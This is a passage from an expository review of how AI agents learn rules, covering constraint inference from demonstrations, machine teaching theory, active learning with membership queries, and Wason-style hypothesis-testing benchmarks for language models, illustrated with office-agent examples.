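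A detour also doesn't show whether the demonstrator was obeying a ban or avoiding a penalty. Liu and colleagues describe an expert who always takes a detour that earns a reward of 9 instead of a shortcut that earns 10. The shortcut might be forbidden, or it might carry a hidden penalty of 1.5, which would reduce its value to 8.5. If the detour's reward later falls to 8, an agent that learned the ban will still take the detour, while an agent that learned the penalty will take the shortcut. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, accept some of this uncertainty. Their method scores each step by its expected reward and its estimated safety, to avoid giving up too much reward for caution.

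All of these inferences also depend on the assumed reward. If staff wait for approval because they enjoy talking to the manager, an agent whose assumed reward depends only on speed will infer a rule that doesn't exist. Chou and colleagues' method can allow for a somewhat inefficient demonstrator, but the learner must be given the degree of inefficiency.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

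Even with plenty of good demonstrations, the learned constraint may differ from the rule the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose a driver has to cross a forest without hitting a tree. A car speeding toward a tree two meters away hasn't hit it yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the crash. A good driver avoids that situation as consistently as the crash itself.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the *failure set*, which contains only the crashes, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains every state from which a crash is unavoidable. They prove that a learner can't distinguish the two sets using safe demonstrations. A driver avoids crashing exactly when they stay out of the tube, because the tube includes the crashes and entering it anywhere else leads to one. The best driving is therefore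 the same whichever set is forbidden.

Under ideal conditions, the learner provably recovers the tube by comparing the states that an unconstrained agent visits with those that the expert visits. If the agent reaches each state at least some of the time, and the expert does the same for each state outside the tube, then the states that only the agent reaches are exactly the tube. Real experts seldom cover every safe state, although demonstrations that span many tasks come closer.

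Qadri and colleagues tested this on two simulated cars that had to steer around a circular obstacle, using Kim and colleagues' method and about 200 demonstrations. One car could change its speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a separate numerical solver had computed, and the less agile car had the larger tube. An agile car can turn away almost at once, so its tube is barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems, so the learner seemed to have recovered the obstacle itself.

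The tube depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, meaning how its actions change its state. If an agile robot uses a constraint learned from a clumsy one, it will be too cautious, avoiding places from which it could still steer clear of the obstacle. A very agile robot's constraint is roughly the obstacle itself, so a clumsy robot can use it without becoming too cautious. But the clumsy robot must plan ahead using its own dynamics, because it may brake too late if it only checks whether its next position is forbidden.

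Under Qadri and colleagues' own definitions, transferring a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one shouldn't cause excess caution, although they expect it to in this case too. If the moderately agile robot can't avoid a crash from a given state, neither can the clumsy one, so the constraint forbids only states that the clumsy robot should avoid anyway.

To recover the obstacle, they suggest learning constraints from robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They haven't tested this yet. An office agent could need a similar correction. If staff need an hour to get a manager's approval for a document and managers leave at five, staff won't promise a same-day document after four. An agent that learns from them may conclude that such promises are forbidden, even if it can get approval in a minute.

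### Simulating the shortcuts

Many methods let an agent try out shortcuts to see what it would do without the constraint. On a real robot, this could cause the very accidents that the constraint is meant to prevent. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate the shortcuts instead. Their method, CF-KKT, works as follows:

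1. It trains a model of the robot's dynamics on safe demonstrations.
2. It takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, randomly varies the actions, and uses the model to predict the results.
3. It keeps a variation if the estimated reward, including what the robot could still earn afterward, is higher than for the original actions.
4. It trains a neural network to mark the demonstrations as safe and these variations as violations.

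If the demonstrator were optimal and the estimates exact, every variation the method keeps would break the constraint somewhere. The network also learns from the demonstrations themselves through an approximation of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Roughly, if a small change to a demonstration would raise its reward, some constraint must be blocking that change.

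Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of flawed behavior, which may include violations. In four simulated mazes, they scored each method by dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two regions covered. The score averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE. In five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced violations by between 34.6% and 96.8%, but the robots earned less reward in three of the tasks. For these five tasks, CF-KKT learned the constraint entirely from safe data, but Zhang and colleagues trained the robots' final behavior partly on the flawed recordings, after filtering them with the constraint.

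They also checked the implied negatives against the true constraints. Depending on the task, 92% to 100% of the variations that the method kept contained a real violation. The method was less reliable at locating the violation within a variation, because it penalizes the average over the whole variation, including any harmless steps. In one task, a running robot must not go too far backward. None of the variations broke this rule on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last step.

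### Treating shortcuts as unlabeled

Positive-unlabeled learning treats demonstrated states as positive examples and leaves the states on higher-reward routes unlabeled, since only some of them are prohibited. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) train a classifier to estimate the chance that a state came from a demonstration, then divide that estimate by the share of permitted states that came from demonstrations. If the share is 50%, a state with a 40% chance of coming from a demonstration has an 80% chance of being permitted. A classifier that treated all unlabeled states as negative would have rejected that state.

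This correction assumes that the expert and the agent visit permitted states in similar proportions. That is reasonable when both follow roughly the same path, but not when the expert takes a long detour. If only the third square of the corridor is forbidden, the expert still avoids the other four squares, so the classifier may reject them too.

Peng and Billard dropped this assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024). Their method treats an unlabeled state as a reliable negative only if it is far enough from every demonstrated state, then trains a classifier on these negatives and the demonstrations. In a test with hidden speed limits, the resulting agent broke the limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for an earlier method that can label demonstrated states as forbidden.

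The distance threshold largely determines how cautious the agent becomes. At a threshold of zero, it treats nearly every state the demonstrator never visited as forbidden. In a task where a robot arm had to reach past tall cylinders, the agent almost never entered the forbidden region, but more than half of the space it learned to avoid was safe. The method also starts with distant negatives, which do little to locate the boundary. Peng and Billard partly make up for this by adding, from each higher-reward route, the state closest to the negatives already identified.

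### What one labeled violation would add

Suppose a supervisor watches the robot enter the five-square corridor and stops it at the first forbidden square, which is the third. The first two squares must then be permitted and only the last two remain in doubt, which reduces the 31 explanations to four. If the supervisor had said only that the run broke a rule somewhere, all 31 would remain, but the label would still confirm that the demonstrator was avoiding a forbidden route and not just one they disliked. A supervisor can also label violations that no efficient demonstrator would be tempted to commit, such as sending the payroll to a newspaper.

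In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and stop it when it first becomes unsafe, so the learner needs neither a known reward nor an optimal demonstrator. The learner raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of a state where the person stopped it. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets this distance so that the alarm catches a chosen share of future errors on average.

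With *N* labeled errors, the method can guarantee to flag at most *N*/(*N* + 1) of future errors without treating every state as unsafe. A 90% guarantee requires nine labeled errors, and 25 allow a guarantee of about 96%. One error isn't enough to set the distance, because there is no other error to compare it with. The guarantee assumes that future errors arise under the same conditions as the labeled ones, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

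Explicit labels don't necessarily distinguish the failure set from the tube. Feldman and colleagues let the person stop the robot as soon as a crash seems imminent, so the learned region reflects that person's caution. To learn where the obstacle itself begins, the program would need labels for actual collisions, which are much safer to collect in simulation.

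## Teachers who choose boundary examples

A teacher who already knows the rule can pick each example for the wrong rules it eliminates, whereas a demonstrator doing its ordinary work reveals the rules only by accident. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples such a teacher needs. A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of labeled examples that fits that rule and no other in the hypothesis space, so any learner that chooses a rule from that space consistent with the labels must choose the right one. The *teaching dimension* of a hypothesis space is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

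### Counting the examples

The allowed message to 50 people and the forbidden one to 51 are a teaching set for the company's limit of 50 recipients, and any other limit can also be taught with at most two examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares teaching with other ways to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples if they come at random, and about ten if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher needs only two examples, one on each side of the threshold and no more than 0.001 apart.

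Rules about several features take more. Suppose the office rules can require a feature to be absent as well as present, so that a company could insist on confidential attachments. Each of the three features can then be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3³ = 27 rules. Three messages teach the rule "approval required and nothing else":

| Message | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Public document to a colleague, approved | Allowed | 8 |
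| Confidential document to an outsider, approved | Allowed | 2 |
| Public document to a colleague, not approved | Forbidden | 1 |

The two allowed messages have only approval in common, so neither the recipient nor the attachment can matter. The near miss shows that approval does matter. If the company could only require features to be present, as in the original eight lists, the first message would be unnecessary.

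The same plan works for any rule that fixes *r* of *n* features. The teacher first gives two positives that agree on the *r* fixed features and differ on all the others, which shows that the others are irrelevant. If the rule fixes every feature, one positive is enough. The teacher then adds one near miss for each fixed feature, for a total of *r* + 2 examples if *r* is less than *n*, and *n* + 1 if *r* equals *n*.

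Goldman and Kearns also prove that no smaller set of examples is enough. One positive example can't show that a feature is irrelevant, because the rule might require the value that the feature has in that example. The teacher also can't use fewer negative examples, because each feature that the rule fixes needs its own near miss, as in the lists of requirements.

With ten features there are 59,049 such rules, and 11 examples are enough to teach any of them. But if "nothing is allowed" is added as one more rule, teaching it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples, or 2ⁿ for n features. The teacher has to label every kind of message as forbidden, because a rule that fixes all ten features allows exactly one kind, and if any kind is left unlabeled, the rule that allows only that kind still fits. If rules could only require features to be present, one example would be enough, because every rule except "nothing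 is allowed" would allow the message that has all ten features, and labeling that message as forbidden would rule them all out.

Numerical ranges work similarly. Suppose an agent may book meetings that start on the hour between 9:00 and 16:00 and last 15 to 60 minutes. The teacher shows two allowed meetings, the earliest and shortest (9:00, 15 minutes) and the latest and longest (16:00, 60 minutes). The teacher also shows four near misses: one an hour too early, one an hour too late, one a minute too short and one a minute too long. A rule with *d* such ranges takes 2 + 2*d* examples, because each near miss can mark only one end of one range.

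These sets are easy to construct because the rules have a simple structure. For an arbitrary collection of rules, Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest teaching set is the same problem as set cover. Each example eliminates some of the wrong rules, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. No known algorithm solves this efficiently in every case, but repeatedly picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, much as Haussler's method picks requirements, produces a set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

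### Learners who expect help

Teaching an empty concept can take an absurd number of examples, because a teaching set has to convince a learner who assumes nothing about the teacher. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) discuss such a case in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*: an agent may write to exactly one of 1,000 clients, or to none. One positive example identifies the permitted client, but teaching "none" takes a negative example for each of the 1,000. A learner who expected the teacher to be helpful would need only one negative example, because the teacher would have shown the permitted client if there were one.

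A teacher and learner must not cooperate through a secret code. They could number all the rules and all the examples, and use example 7 to mean rule 7 whatever its label. The teacher could then convey any rule with one example, but the learner would have inferred nothing from it. Most of the literature uses a ban on collusion that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. It requires the teacher's labels to be true, and a learner that has reached the right rule must keep it when it gets further true examples. The numbering code fails this test because if example 8 arrives as well as example 7, and both labels fit both rules, the learner can't tell which example was the signal.

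Three kinds of cooperation respect the ban.

*Recursive teaching* sets aside the rules with the smallest teaching sets, finds which of the remaining rules are now easiest to teach, and repeats. Each rule's examples need to distinguish it only from the rules that haven't been set aside. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples any rule needs in this process. In the client example it is one, because "none" is left until the end, when there are no other rules to distinguish it from.

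Zilles and colleagues prove that the recursive teaching dimension is two for rules that fix some of *n* features, however large *n* is and even if "nothing is allowed" is one of the rules. To teach "approval required", the teacher shows only two allowed messages, which differ in everything except approval. A learner that trusts the teacher to vary every feature that doesn't matter can conclude that approval is required without seeing a near miss.

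In *preference-based teaching*, the teacher and learner share a ranking of the rules. The learner adopts the highest-ranked rule that fits the examples, so the teacher doesn't need to rule out any rule ranked below the true one. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) shows that this method takes as many examples as recursive teaching when the number of rules is finite, but can take far fewer when it is infinite. For instance, a learner that prefers narrower intervals can learn the interval from 0 to any number *a* from one positive example at *a*.

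For the recipient limits, the ranking determines which side of the boundary the teacher should show. A learner that prefers the strictest limit needs only the allowed message to 50 people, while one that prefers the most permissive rule, even if that means no limit at all, needs only the forbidden message to 51. A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preference needs to show both.

*No-clash teaching* drops the ranking. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) requires only that, for any two rules, at least one example used to teach one of them doesn't fit the other. Suppose four offices stand in a ring, North, East, South and West, and an agent may write to two neighboring ones. Ordinarily the teacher has to name both offices. In no-clash teaching, the teacher names only the first one going clockwise, so "North is allowed" teaches the rule "North and East".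 That example also fits "West and North", but the teacher would have taught that rule with West. No ranking could achieve this, because each rule would have to rank above the one before it, all the way round the ring.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that no method that respects the ban can use fewer examples than the no-clash teaching dimension. Nobody has found a hypothesis space in which this number exceeds the VC dimension, which governs how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination. Whether the no-clash dimension can ever exceed it is still an open question, according to Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*. They settle the question for one family of rules, in which each rule covers one point on a map and the points directly connected to it, and none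 of the connections cross. They show that two examples per rule are always enough for this family, while the best earlier bound was five.

If the teacher may use only positive examples, some of these maps need four examples. One case is like teaching whether an agent may write to all four of its clients or to all but one. With only positive examples, a teacher of "all four" has to show every client, since any client left out might be the excluded one. With negative examples, the teacher can convey each narrower rule by showing its one forbidden client, so a cooperative learner can take any single allowed client to mean "all four".

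Looser forms of cooperation can fail when the learner gets more information. Zilles and colleagues describe one in which the teacher shows only the part of a teaching set that distinguishes it from the teaching sets of other rules. Suppose messages have one, two or three recipients. The teacher can convey "at most two" by showing that a message to three people is forbidden, and "at most one" by showing that a message to one person is allowed. A learner that sees both examples can't tell which rule is meant, because both examples fit both rules. The scheme uses no secret numbering, and Zilles and colleagues count it as free of coding tricks by their own definition, but it violates Goldman and Mathias's ban.

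### Linear classifiers

Many standard learning programs have a built-in preference. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the offset, and classifies the example as positive if the total is above zero. Its boundary is where the total equals zero. If the features are continuous, no finite teaching set exists in the original sense, because there is always room for other boundaries between the closest positive and negative examples. But a support vector machine (SVM) uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap on both sides. One positive and one negative example are enough to teach it a boundary exactly, if that boundary runs midway between them and at right angles to the line joining them.

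The two examples needn't be close together, so for this learner the negative doesn't have to be a near miss. Closeness is still useful if the teacher isn't sure how the learner picks a boundary. For a threshold, a positive and a negative example 0.001 apart limit the error to 0.001 for any learner that classifies both correctly.

The number of examples a linear classifier needs also depends on whether the teacher wants it to learn the exact weights and offset or only the boundary. Doubling the weights and offset doubles the classifier's totals but doesn't move the boundary. Liu and Zhu (2015) calculated the number of examples for both goals in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*. In their formulas, λ is the strength of the penalty that pulls the learner's weights toward zero, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of the target weights.

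| Goal for an SVM | Boundary must pass through zero | Boundary can be anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boundary | 1 | 2 |
| Exact weights | λ‖w‖², rounded up | About 2 × (λ‖w‖²/2, rounded up) |

With λ = 1 and ‖w‖² = 10, teaching the exact weights of an SVM with an offset takes about ten examples, and teaching the boundary takes two. Because of the penalty on large weights, each example can move the weights only a limited distance from zero, so large weights need many examples. A teacher who cares only about the boundary can aim for smaller weights that produce the same boundary. For logistic regression, which turns the weighted total into a probability, the boundary also takes one or two examples, and the exact weights take more as λ or ‖w‖² grows.

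The order of examples can also matter for learners that update after each one. Zhu and colleagues mention in their overview that the perceptron, an early linear classifier of this kind, has much better guarantees of learning quickly if examples far from the boundary come before those close to it. Winston's student Barnwell similarly warned against starting with edge cases.

### Teacher and learner reasoning about each other

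People aren't normally told which teaching scheme to use. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model how they could work one out as they go. The teacher tends to choose examples that would lead the learner to believe the right rule, and the learner interprets each example as the choice of such a teacher:

P(teacher picks the example | rule) ∝ P(learner believes the rule | example)^α

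P(learner believes the rule | example) ∝ P(teacher picks the example | rule) × P(rule)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(rule) is how plausible the learner found the rule beforehand. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favors the best examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks any true example at random, and as α grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best one. Each formula depends on the other, so the model's solution is a pair of strategies that satisfies both.

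A small case illustrates the effect. Suppose a company's limit is one, two or three recipients, all equally likely, and the learner sees one allowed message, which has two recipients. With α = 1, its conclusion depends on how it thinks someone selected the message:

| Assumed source of the message | "At most two" | "At most three" |
|---|---|---|
| Picked without regard to the rule | 50% | 50% |
| Drawn at random from the allowed sizes | 60% | 40% |
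| Chosen by a teacher who expects a learner like the one in the top row | 69% | 31% |
| Chosen by a teacher who reasons about the learner's reasoning, and so on without end | 100% | 0% |

If the limit were three, a good teacher would probably have shown a message with three recipients. When the teacher and learner both follow this reasoning to its conclusion, they arrive at the convention that the teacher shows a message with as many recipients as the limit allows. This is the same convention as in preference-based teaching, except that nobody agreed on a ranking in advance.

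The researchers tested the idea with a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle and marks two points, each labeled as inside or outside it, and a learner tries to infer the rectangle from them. A complete teaching set would take six points: two opposite corners and one near miss just outside each of the four sides. With only two points, the learner also has to consider why the teacher chose them. If both points are inside, opposite corners are the natural choice, because every other rectangle that contains both is larger, and a teacher with a larger rectangle in mind would have marked points further apart. A negative point is best at excluding larger rectangles when it lies just outside a side, because it then rules out every rectangle that covers the target and extends past that point.

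The model fit people's choices and inferences well in this task and in others about typical category members and about cause and effect. In an earlier study with a teaching game, Shafto and Goodman found that learners drew stronger conclusions from examples a teacher had picked for them.

People also choose examples deliberately when the rules are complicated. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings, by giving strings that matched or didn't. Their examples came in clusters and did not resemble independent random draws. The paper also adds reasoning about the teacher to an existing learning program, as a proof of concept that software can use this structure.

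### When teacher and learner misjudge each other

All these savings depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Suppose the message with two recipients came at random from a log. A learner that assumes a teacher chose it will be certain that the limit is two, but will be wrong 40% of the time.

The danger grows with the number of features. Suppose a company allows every message, all eight kinds are equally common, and an agent sees two random messages from the log. If it assumes a teacher chose them, it will infer that any feature they share is required. Two random messages differ in all three features only one time in eight, so the agent will infer at least one false requirement the other seven times. With ten features, it will do so 1,023 times out of 1,024. A learner that assumes nothing about how the messages were chosen would leave open whether the shared features are required.

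A learner that makes the opposite mistake, assuming a teacher's examples are random, learns less from them than it could. It still considers "at most three" quite likely after the teacher has shown it the best possible example of "at most two".

A teacher can also misjudge the learner's preferences. If a manager shows only the allowed message to 50 people and the agent prefers the most permissive rule that fits, it will conclude that there is no limit. Adding the forbidden message to 51 people prevents this mistake. Similarly, including the near miss without approval uses one more message than a cooperative learner needs, but it makes the lesson work for any learner that considers the same 27 rules. For a rule that fixes nine of ten features, the same protection takes 11 examples instead of two.

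Even a full teaching set can fail if the learner considers features the teacher overlooked. Suppose the agent also notices when messages are sent, and all three messages in the teaching set went out during office hours. Two rules then fit, "approved" and "approved and during office hours". If the forbidden message went out at night and the allowed ones during the day, a third rule also fits, "during office hours", and the near miss has become a far miss. But if one of the allowed messages had gone out at night and the forbidden one during the day, the set would still have worked. Teachers can therefore guard against features they haven't thought of by making the allowed cases as different from each other as possible and changing as little as possible in each near miss. Winston's lessons had the reverse problem when the program couldn't represent a feature the teacher was using.

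The overview by Zhu and colleagues gives a numerical example of a teacher with a wrong model of the learner. The learner fits a line through zero to a single point (*x*, *y*), with a penalty λ that pulls the slope toward zero, and the resulting slope is *xy*/(*x*² + λ). A teacher who wants a slope of 1 and believes that λ is 1 shows the point (1, 2), because 2/(1 + 1) = 1. If λ is actually 2, the learner gets a slope of 2/3. A learner that has the teacher's assumed value of λ can correct the error by replacing the point with (1, 3), which gives 3/(1 + 2) = 1.

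One set of examples generally can't teach several different learners perfectly, even if the teacher understands each of them. The teacher can choose the set that works best for the average learner or the one that minimizes the worst learner's errors. With a single learner, the teacher can show a few examples, ask for a prediction about a new case, and use the answer to improve its model of the learner.

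A learner that doesn't yet have the rule may still be able to tell its teacher what kind of examples would help. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a program could explain to its human teacher that, to teach a threshold of 0.3, they should show it a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. If the teacher still chooses badly, the learner can start asking about cases itself.

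## Learners who ask about borderline cases

Unlike a teacher, a learner that chooses its own questions does not know the answers in advance. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a learner might ask someone who knows the rule. The simplest is the *membership query*, a question about whether a particular case belongs to the concept. An office agent makes one when it shows the manager a draft message and asks whether it may send it.

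### Splitting the version space

A membership query divides the version space into the rules that allow the case and the rules that forbid it. The answer eliminates one group, but the learner can't tell in advance which one. The safest query therefore divides the rules evenly, so that either answer eliminates half of them. Since *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, a learner that starts with *N* rules needs at least log₂ *N* questions in the worst case.

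After the first allowed message in the office, eight lists of requirements remain. If they are equally likely, the agent's options compare as follows:

| Features the message lacks | Rules left after "yes" | Rules left after "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Three | 1 | 7 | 6.25 |

The agent should ask about messages that each lack one feature, as in the card task of Bruner and colleagues. Identifying the rule this way takes one question per feature, so three features need three questions and ten features need ten. A teacher who knows that the company has no requirements would show the message that lacks all three features, but a learner who asks about that message is unlikely to identify the rule from the answer.

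In some hypothesis spaces, no question splits the remaining rules evenly. If an agent may write to exactly one of 1,000 clients, each "no" eliminates a single rule, and the agent may need 999 questions. Angluin proves that the same problem arises for rules that can require each of *n* features to be present or absent. Some of these rules allow only one kind of message, so a learner may need at least 2ⁿ − 1 membership queries, or 1,023 for ten features. Once a demonstration has shown the learner one allowed message, ten questions are enough.

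Angluin also considers a more demanding question, the *equivalence query*, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and the other person confirms it or gives a counterexample. If the learner may propose any rule, it can propose one that labels each case the way most of the remaining rules do. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so about log₂ *N* proposals are enough. With the 1,000 clients, the first proposal is that the agent may write to nobody, and the manager corrects this by naming the one permitted client. But Angluin doubts that experts can reliably confirm a whole rule, and suggests testing the proposal on random labeled cases instead.

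A learner can be fast without halving the version space at every step. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) constructs a class of rules in which the learner needs up to *n* questions to find the true rule's group and another *n* to identify the rule within that group. Eliminating the first half of the rules may take at least *n*/2 questions, but once the learner knows the group, each answer gives one binary digit of the rule's number.

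### Searching for a threshold

A learner searching for a threshold can always choose a case that splits the remaining range in half, so it needs far fewer cases than a learner that sees random ones. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues give the error for a threshold between 0 and 1. After *n* random cases, the error is on the order of 1/*n*. If the learner always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range, the error after *n* questions is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

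| Labeled cases | Random cases: error around | Chosen cases: error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |

Suppose the company's limit is 50 recipients, and the agent knows only that it lies between 1 and 64. The agent can find the limit in six questions by asking about messages to 33 people (yes), 49 (yes), 57 (no), 53 (no), 51 (no) and 50 (yes). A teacher would have shown only the last two cases, but the agent needed the first four to narrow the range.

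Ordinary bisection fails if one answer is wrong, because the learner then searches the wrong half. A more careful method chooses each question to divide the probability in half instead of the range. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the first answer puts the threshold below 0.5, there is still a 10% chance that it lies above, so the learner next tests a point at about 0.28 instead of 0.25. Castro and colleagues cite a proof that the expected error of a version of this method still shrinks exponentially.

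They also tested 33 students, who had to work out at which shape an alien egg becomes more likely to hatch a bird than a snake. Some students saw random eggs, some chose which eggs to hatch, and others watched eggs chosen by the algorithm. Students who chose for themselves did better than those who saw random eggs when few results were misleading, but not when 40% were. The algorithm's choices helped most when many results were misleading, but only six students saw those choices.

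In this experiment, a misleading result was equally likely for every egg. Castro and colleagues mention that it may be more natural to assume errors become rarer further from the boundary. If so, people answer the most informative questions least reliably.

### Questions that people can't answer

A well-known attempt to use membership queries with human judges failed for this reason. Baum and Lang had earlier tried query learning on artificial target functions, which a computer can evaluate exactly. In 1992, they applied it to handwritten digits and asked people for the labels. According to Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, the algorithm typically generated something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people labeled these images very inconsistently.

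A case that is borderline for the learner can be easy for the person. The manager knows at once that a message to 51 people breaks a limit of 50, even if the agent is unsure. The blurred image was difficult because the boundary between a 5 and a 7 is vague, and because the algorithm had produced a shape that nobody would have written. Angluin anticipated a related problem in 1988, noting that a program might have difficulty generating a realistic X-ray with exactly the features its question required. An office agent can reduce the problem by starting from a real message and changing one feature.

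Repeating a question corrects random slips, but doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake every time. Angluin and colleagues therefore study a learner that questions someone who may answer "I don't know". In one version, the final rule can classify those cases either way, on the view that if people can't identify a blurry example, the program's answer doesn't matter. They show that the learner can still learn some kinds of rule efficiently if there aren't too many such cases.

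That freedom suits classifying digits better than choosing actions. If the manager doesn't know whether a message is allowed, the agent shouldn't assume it may decide for itself. It can hold the message until someone decides, and asking may reveal that the company has no rule for such cases yet.

### Testing a guess from inside and outside

People often work with one guess at a time instead of a whole version space, and the best question then depends on how the guess is wrong. Peter Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) introduced a task for studying this. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, learns whether each one fits, and announces the rule when confident. Most people think of something like "increasing by 2" and try sets such as 6, 8, 10. These sets always fit, because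 the rule is "any increasing numbers".

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Failing to Falsify* that six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 eventually found it. Those who were right the first time had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Many psychologists took this as evidence of a general bias toward confirming one's beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disagreed. They argued that people follow a "positive test strategy" of trying cases they expect to fit, and that this works badly in Wason's task because the usual guess is too narrow. Other hidden rules would make the same guess, "increasing by 2", wrong in other ways:

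| Hidden rule | Problem with the guess | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Outside the guess: 2, 4, 7 fits |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Inside the guess: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps the rule | Either: 1, 3, 5 doesn't fit, and 4, 6, 2 does |

An agent needs both kinds of test. If it asks only about messages it believes are forbidden, it can discover that it is too cautious, but not that it is too permissive. To find a missing prohibition, it has to ask about messages it would otherwise have sent. It can't ask about all of them, so it makes sense to choose ones that differ in a new way from any the manager has already allowed.

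A change in wording can also lead people to test both sides. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues in which the experimenter answered "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". Participants treated these as two rules to discover and tried examples they expected to fit each one. Although they made even fewer tests that they expected to fail, they solved the task much more often, because an example that fit their guess for MED was also one that didn't fit their guess for DAX.

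### Language models in Wason's task

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts the task for language models, using categories instead of numbers. The hidden rule might be "animal", and the game might begin with a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates. The model has 20 turns to test other sets of three items or guess the rule. A second copy of the same model judges the answers.

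The researchers tested 12 models on 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding 75% of the rules, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, found 41%. GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, found only 12%.

Models that devoted a larger share of their tests to cases that fit their current guess found fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). The pattern also held in an analysis of individual games that allowed for differences between models. Going from no such tests to only such tests lowered the odds of success about 60-fold. Errors by the judging copy had no clear effect.

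These results don't show that outside tests are better in general. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the games so that a model's first guess would usually be too narrow, and a check of each turn confirmed that this was the most common situation. Inside tests would do better in a benchmark where the guesses were too broad.

Good testing also can't make up for failing to consider the right kind of rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, instead of about what the words referred to.

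Jhaveri and colleagues used number rules and allowed 45 rounds of guessing and testing. They tested eight models but count them as 11 because they ran Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B always reason first, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and GPT-4o don't.

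The researchers compared Wason's instructions with two alternatives based on research with people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to take one property of its previous example and construct a new example that is opposite in that respect. This resembles the card task. "Dual goal" uses the DAX and MED labels and asks for both rules. Averaging the results for each group gives these success rates:

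| | Wason's instructions | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's main result, a rise from 42% to 56%, matches the average of the two alternatives for the thinking models. For models run without thinking, the more complicated instructions lowered success on average.

Learners can also improve without testing more cases outside their guess. Under Wason's instructions, the three Qwen3 models found more rules in thinking mode, even though a smaller share of their tests contradicted their guess. Thinking presumably helped them come up with better rules to test.

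Training can make the habit last without the special instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on tests that the models had produced while thinking in opposites. The trained models did better under the ordinary instructions. They also did better on another task, working out which objects switch on a machine, but still worse than models given the special instructions for that task.

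Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the success rates say little about what the best current models can do.

### Systems that ask people about edge cases

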